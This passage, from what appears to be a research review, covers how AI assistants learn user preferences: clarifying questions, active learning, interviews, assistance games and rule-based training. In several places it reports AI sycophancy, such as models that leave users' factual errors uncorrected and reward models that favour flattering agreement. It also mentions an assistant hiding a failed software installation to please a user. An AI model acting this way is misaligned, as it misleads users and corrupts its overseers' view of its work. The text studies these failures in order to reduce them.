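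The same study also tested rewards from AI judges instead of people. The researchers selected 20 admirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, and had Claude Opus write marking criteria for each. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. For each value, the researchers used GRPO to train one version of a small Llama model on these criteria and another on opposite criteria that played the value down. For all 20 values, the version trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than its opposite, by three percentage points on average. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. Replacing human raters doesn't remove the problem if the written criteria reward agreement as if it were kindness, but the effect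 was modest even for values chosen to produce it.

The tests used synthetic users, messages designed to provoke sycophancy, and an AI grader, so the rates don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. The 14 models also didn't include the flagship releases of autumn 2026. Even so, the gap between the best and worst models is too wide for the test design to explain. Some developers have nearly eliminated sycophantic agreement on these messages, although the study doesn't identify which part of their training made the difference.

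## When is it better to ask than to infer, and what else helps?

A developer can get more out of existing feedback by penalising agreement, waiting for hindsight or estimating who copies what. A system can also ask the user directly. But someone who wants a recipe may not want to answer a series of questions first, so the system has to decide whether a question is worth the user's time.

### When a question is worth its cost

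Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a user wanting a short answer rather than a long one, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0.1 for asking. If the model guesses, its expected loss is 0.3. If it asks and the reply makes the preference clear, its loss is 0.1, so it should ask. If the probability were above 90%, guessing would have the lower expected loss.

Suppose the model's confidence comes from a single past click on a short answer, and the two preferences seemed equally likely before the click. If the preferred length is worth one point more, the Boltzmann model gives a probability of σ(β) that the user prefers short answers. For a user with β = 0.85, the click justifies 70% confidence. If the developer overestimates how reliable clicks are and assumes β = 2.94, the same click gives 95% confidence. The model then calculates an expected loss of 0.05 from guessing, so it doesn't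 ask. The true expected loss is still 0.3, and asking could have revealed the mistake.

The benefit of an answer is called its value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for a question $q$ as

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Here $V(b)$ is the expected result of the best action under the current beliefs $b$, and $b_y$ is the beliefs after hearing the answer $y$. The system should ask if the question's value exceeds the penalty for asking. In the example, $V(b)$ is −0.3 and either answer raises it to 0, so the question is worth 0.3. If the penalty for a wrong guess were only 0.2, the question would be worth 0.06 and the system should guess.

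However, the reply may be unreliable. If users name the length they would prefer only 75% of the time, asking leaves an expected loss of 0.25 plus 0.1 for the question, or 0.35 in total, which is worse than guessing. In this example, asking is better only if replies are right more than 80% of the time. Someone with no view about length will probably answer anyway, and that answer provides no useful information.

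Some answers to clarifying questions remove uncertainty without changing what the system should do. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the wood is probably more valuable.

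Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities by assigning probabilities to what the user might want and generating possible replies. They compared this method with alternatives such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The tasks were guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and flight recommendation. In the flight task, the model saw five of a user's past choices and could ask questions before predicting the next choice. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition.

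The method did worse when the penalty for asking questions was higher. In a set of games that mixed animals with diagnoses, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while a model that never asked would have scored 0. If the model's probability estimates were accurate, the method should do no worse on average than never asking, so the estimates were probably wrong. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' confidence predicted their accuracy less well on diagnoses than on animals.

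The burden a question places on a person is also hard to measure. Dong and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, but acknowledge that real mental effort is more complicated. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person supervising several tasks at once, for whom a question about one task takes attention that another may need. An agent can sometimes avoid asking by looking for the missing information itself.

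A system can also act first and let the user correct it. Suppose a user who wanted a longer answer can write "longer, please", for a total loss of 0.2. Guessing then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, which is less than the loss from asking. But this only works if users complain. If half of them leave instead and bear the full loss of 1, the expected loss rises to 0.18 and the model should ask. Correction also doesn't help when an action can't be undone, such as when an agent has already sent an email.

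*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in the calculation. Its system keeps a weighted list of things the user might mean and compares the value of asking with the value of acting. When users could easily correct answers, it often calculated that a question would add nothing. On a household planning task without such corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, with about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, tended to ask less when the researchers had them reason for longer. The users in these tests were language models, so the results don't show how much real people mind being asked.

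### Choosing the most informative comparison

Before training, a developer can choose which questions to put to raters. Active learning picks the question whose answer should change the system's beliefs the most. Ghosal and colleagues write this as

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\theta \mid c, x)\,\|\,P(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ is the person's choice and θ stands for the numbers that define the reward. The KL divergence measures how far the answer moves the beliefs.

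Suppose a rater prefers either friendly or formal emails, and either short or long ones, with all four combinations equally likely. Comparing a short friendly email with a long friendly one reveals which length the rater prefers. This yields one bit, the amount of information in a fair coin toss. Comparing a short friendly email with a long formal one yields only half a bit, because half of the possible raters like one feature of each email and would choose at random. If raters mistakenly choose the length they dislike one time in five, the first comparison yields only 0.28 bits.

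Ghosal and colleagues found that the best kind of question depends on how reliable people are. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were highly reliable, because a demonstration is a choice among many options. Unreliable people often pick options that reveal little about their preferences, and a comparison can leave those options out. In a study with seven people and a deliberately awkward interface for demonstrations, estimating reliability (β) for each kind of feedback improved the inferred rewards, particularly when the program also chose which kind to request.

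That study was tiny, and the formula doesn't account for how much time and effort each answer takes. It also can't distinguish between rewards the developer never thought to include. If the list of possible preferences contains only tone and length, no choice of comparisons will reveal that the rater cares about legal accuracy.

### Interviewing the user

A model can instead ask people about their wishes in ordinary language, which lets them mention things the developer didn't anticipate. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked open questions in some interviews, asked yes-or-no questions in others, and invented borderline cases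 for people to judge in the rest. It then predicted each person's answers to new cases. The study tested these interviews and several alternatives with 388 people.

In six of ten settings, GPT-4 made better predictions after an interview than after reading participants' own descriptions of their preferences. Yes-or-no questions worked better than written descriptions on every subject. For articles, interviews also worked better than having people label examples, even when a program had chosen a varied set. These advantages were statistically significant only for some of the comparisons on articles and email addresses. Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

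One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse when it read people's descriptions than when it had no information. A borderline case can reveal a preference that people forget to mention when they describe their rules.

An interview might also change the preferences it is meant to elicit. Li and colleagues compared the later judgements of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had only written a description, and found no sign of a shift. But a five-minute interview about email addresses is a mild test, and a long conversation about a marriage might have more influence.

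### Training a model to ask

Language models can ask good questions when told to, but *Let Me Clarify* (2026) says they still rarely ask for clarification in practice. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to preference training, which rewards a single highly rated response and so discourages a model from replying with a question. The benefit of a good question appears only in a later response, which someone rating a single reply never sees.

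One remedy is to score a question by the final answer it leads to. In a method that *Let Me Clarify* attributes to Zhang and colleagues, simulated users answer each candidate question, and the model then gives its final answer. The questions that lead to more accurate answers become the preferred examples for DPO.

Pranav M R and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with image generation as the task. They started from very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a natural request. A simulated user who had the full description answered the assistant's questions without volunteering anything else. The assistant then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the missing details that this description contained:

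$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{missing details recovered}}{\text{missing details}}$$

When the assistant could ask one question for each missing detail, it recovered 28% of the details before training and 78% after. Without questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. Even after training, the assistant usually asked too few questions when it could decide when to stop, and recovery fell by between 7 and 13 percentage points.

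The researchers then tested the trained assistant on 76 people in 456 sessions, following a plan they had registered in advance. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered questions for as long as they liked.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Answers per session | 4.90 | 2.81 |
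| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Length of session | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The images improved almost twice as much, with fewer questions and less time, so training on simulated users carried over to real ones. But each question was about 21 words longer, and each answer was about 17 words longer. Participants may have stopped earlier because they had conveyed what mattered or because the longer questions were tiring. The study didn't measure how demanding they found the sessions or how satisfied they were with the images.

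The participants also had the photograph in front of them throughout. A person who asks for help with a difficult letter often has no clear idea of the result, and may work out what they want only while reading a draft. Simulated users could hide this problem, because the developer gives each one a fixed goal. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate human judgements fairly well for articles and email addresses, but not for moral questions.

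### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant starts out uncertain and learns from what the person does. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The two players aim to maximise

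$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{\,t-1} R(s_t,\, a^{\text{human}}_t,\, a^{\text{assistant}}_t;\, \theta)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, the two $a_t$ are the players' actions, γ makes later rewards count for less, and θ is the goal that only the person knows.

Ordinary RLHF trains the policy to maximize the reward model's scores. An assistance game instead rewards the assistant for achieving the person's actual goal, θ, and uses their approval only as evidence about that goal. An assistant that hid a failed software installation might please the user, but it would earn no reward if the goal was working software. Asking questions also becomes worthwhile without a special reward, because a better idea of the goal leads to better actions later.

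Until recently, researchers could solve such games only when there were a few possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than $10^{400}$. It is set in a version of the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. Each block that brings the building closer to the plan earns a point, and each wrong block loses one.

PPO barely learned to help because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, the method Laidlaw and colleagues propose, one neural network predicts both the house plan and the person's next action. A separate search procedure, adapted from the Go-playing program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to look ahead and decide what to do. With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from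 200 to 158.

Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant fine-tuned to imitate one. Players also needed fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed the others like them. These are good results for a method that had previously worked only on toy problems, but the imitator was fine-tuned on only nine recorded building sessions with a human helper. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test a full version of RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

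The assistant can learn the goal from a person's actions only if it knows how people act. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human player. The two that assumed players choose nearly the best action finished 96% or more of the house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. One of these two was close to the Boltzmann model. Models that imitated recorded players predicted individual actions much better but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which finished 44%. An assistant that assumed players were experts could mistake a beginner's error for part of the plan. Assistance games therefore need a model of human behaviour as much as RLHF does.

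Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the approach to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a written goal, and another would judge whether the conversation achieved it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have since used assistance games to decide when to ask, but without training the model. Both approaches need someone to write the goals and define success. The mathematics is also incomplete. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that AssistanceZero and an earlier algorithm work well in experiments, but that provably optimal learning in such games had remained an open problem.

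### Principles, rubrics and prohibitions

Developers can also write down what they want instead of inferring it from choices. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method from 2022, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own responses. A rubric is more specific. It lists criteria for a response and gives marks for each. Pranav M R and colleagues effectively used a rubric as their reward, with a yes-or-no check for every missing detail, such as "Is the car red?". Giving more marks for important details hardly changed the results.

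Those checks were reliable because a complete description of the photograph existed. Most requests have no equivalent, so the developer has to guess what a good answer would contain. Criteria that sound admirable can also reward the wrong thing, like the "social harmony" criteria that favoured leaving users' mistakes uncorrected.

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that developers should rely more on prohibitions. Which response is better depends on who is asking and why, and on many qualities that affect each other. No finite set of comparisons can capture all of that, so a model may learn a superficial substitute, such as agreeing with the user. Mistakes are easier to define. For example, a reader can check whether an answer invents a citation without deciding what the ideal answer would be. Each new prohibition rules out more bad responses, and Cheng expects that with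 enough of them, nearly everything left will be acceptable.

Cheng presents no new experiments but cites several methods that learn mainly or entirely from bad examples. One of them, Negative Sample Reinforcement, only penalises wrong answers, yet it matched PPO on mathematics benchmarks. This can work because the model already answers correctly some of the time, so making wrong answers rarer makes right ones more common. But a program can check mathematical answers, and this result doesn't show that people can identify bad advice as reliably.

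Some of the other evidence is weaker. Cheng cites KTO as support because it is based on loss aversion, but KTO's inventors recommend giving good examples at least as much total weight as bad ones. Cheng also attributes Claude's lower sycophancy to its constitution, but Anthropic trained Claude on human preferences too, and the reward model behind Claude 2 often scored persuasive agreement with a misconception above a plain correction.

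A prohibition also doesn't determine which of the allowed responses to choose. Suppose a base policy writes a friendly email to the landlord 45% of the time, a formal one 45% of the time, and one with an invented date 10% of the time. Forbidding invented dates gives an even split between friendly and formal, whatever the user needs. Refusing to write the email wouldn't break the rule either. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions, and proposes keeping preference training for them.

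Prohibitions are also not always as clear as Cheng suggests. "Do not invent a date" needs little interpretation, but "do not give harmful advice" depends on what counts as harm, and raters who judged the same requests for harm often disagreed with each other and with themselves. Rules can also conflict. For example, a model that must not contradict users or state falsehoods can say little to someone who thinks antibiotics cure colds. Prohibitions seem most useful for faults that people can recognise and agree on, but people must still decide which faults to prohibit and how to settle conflicts between rules.

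### What a developer can check

A developer who trains on inferred preferences can test whether the inference works, provided the test doesn't use the same signal. Judged by hearts alone, Meta's aggressive version would have looked like a success, but its score on a separate measure of helpfulness fell. OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update were a weaker check because they relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the training. Pranav M R and colleagues provide a better example. They trained their assistant on details recovered from simulated users, then tested it with real people and measured how closely the images matched.

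Limiting the weight of inferred signals can reduce the damage when they are wrong. In the earlier example, where the main reward favours a correction and the thumbs reward favours a flattering answer, the correction still scores higher overall as long as the thumbs reward has less than a third of the total weight. The same holds for a reward inferred from behaviour. But if the inferred score can grow without limit, this protection disappears. If the flattering answer led by 5 on that score instead of 1, it would win even at a weight of 10%, so the developer needs to cap the score as well as its weight.

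In Meta's experiment, the helpfulness score fell by 16% when hearts had a weight of 0.3 and by 4% when they had a weight of 0.1. The lower weight reduced the harm but didn't prevent it. The researchers weren't looking for a safe limit on the weight, and the right limit will differ between products.

The developer can also ask a random sample of users whether they liked a response, including users who didn't react to it. In the boiler example, copying ranked the factual answer above the conversational one, although 70% of users liked the factual answer and 90% liked the conversational one. Asking 200 users about each answer would estimate those shares to within about six and four percentage points, respectively, which is precise enough to rank the answers correctly. Comparing the replies with the log would also show how often people who like each kind of answer copy it, which is the information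 ImplicitRM lacks.

A low response rate makes the sample less informative. If a quarter of the users don't reply, and the rest answer in the same proportions as before, the share who liked the factual answer could be anywhere from 52.5% to 77.5%, and the share who liked the conversational answer anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5%. Because these ranges overlap, the replies alone would no longer settle which answer people prefer. The timing of the question also matters. In the simulated shop, buyers rated the two chatbots almost the same until they learned what they had bought.

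Asking a random sample of users can also reveal the overconfidence in the first example. The developer takes cases where the model assigns a 95% probability to the user wanting a short answer, and asks 100 of those users at random. If only about 70 want one, the developer can lower the assumed β from 2.94 to 0.85, and the model will start asking. If the 95% figure is right, each question loses 0.1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.05, so the check produces a net loss of 5. If the true figure is 70%, each question avoids an expected loss of 0.3, so the check has already produced a net gain of 20.
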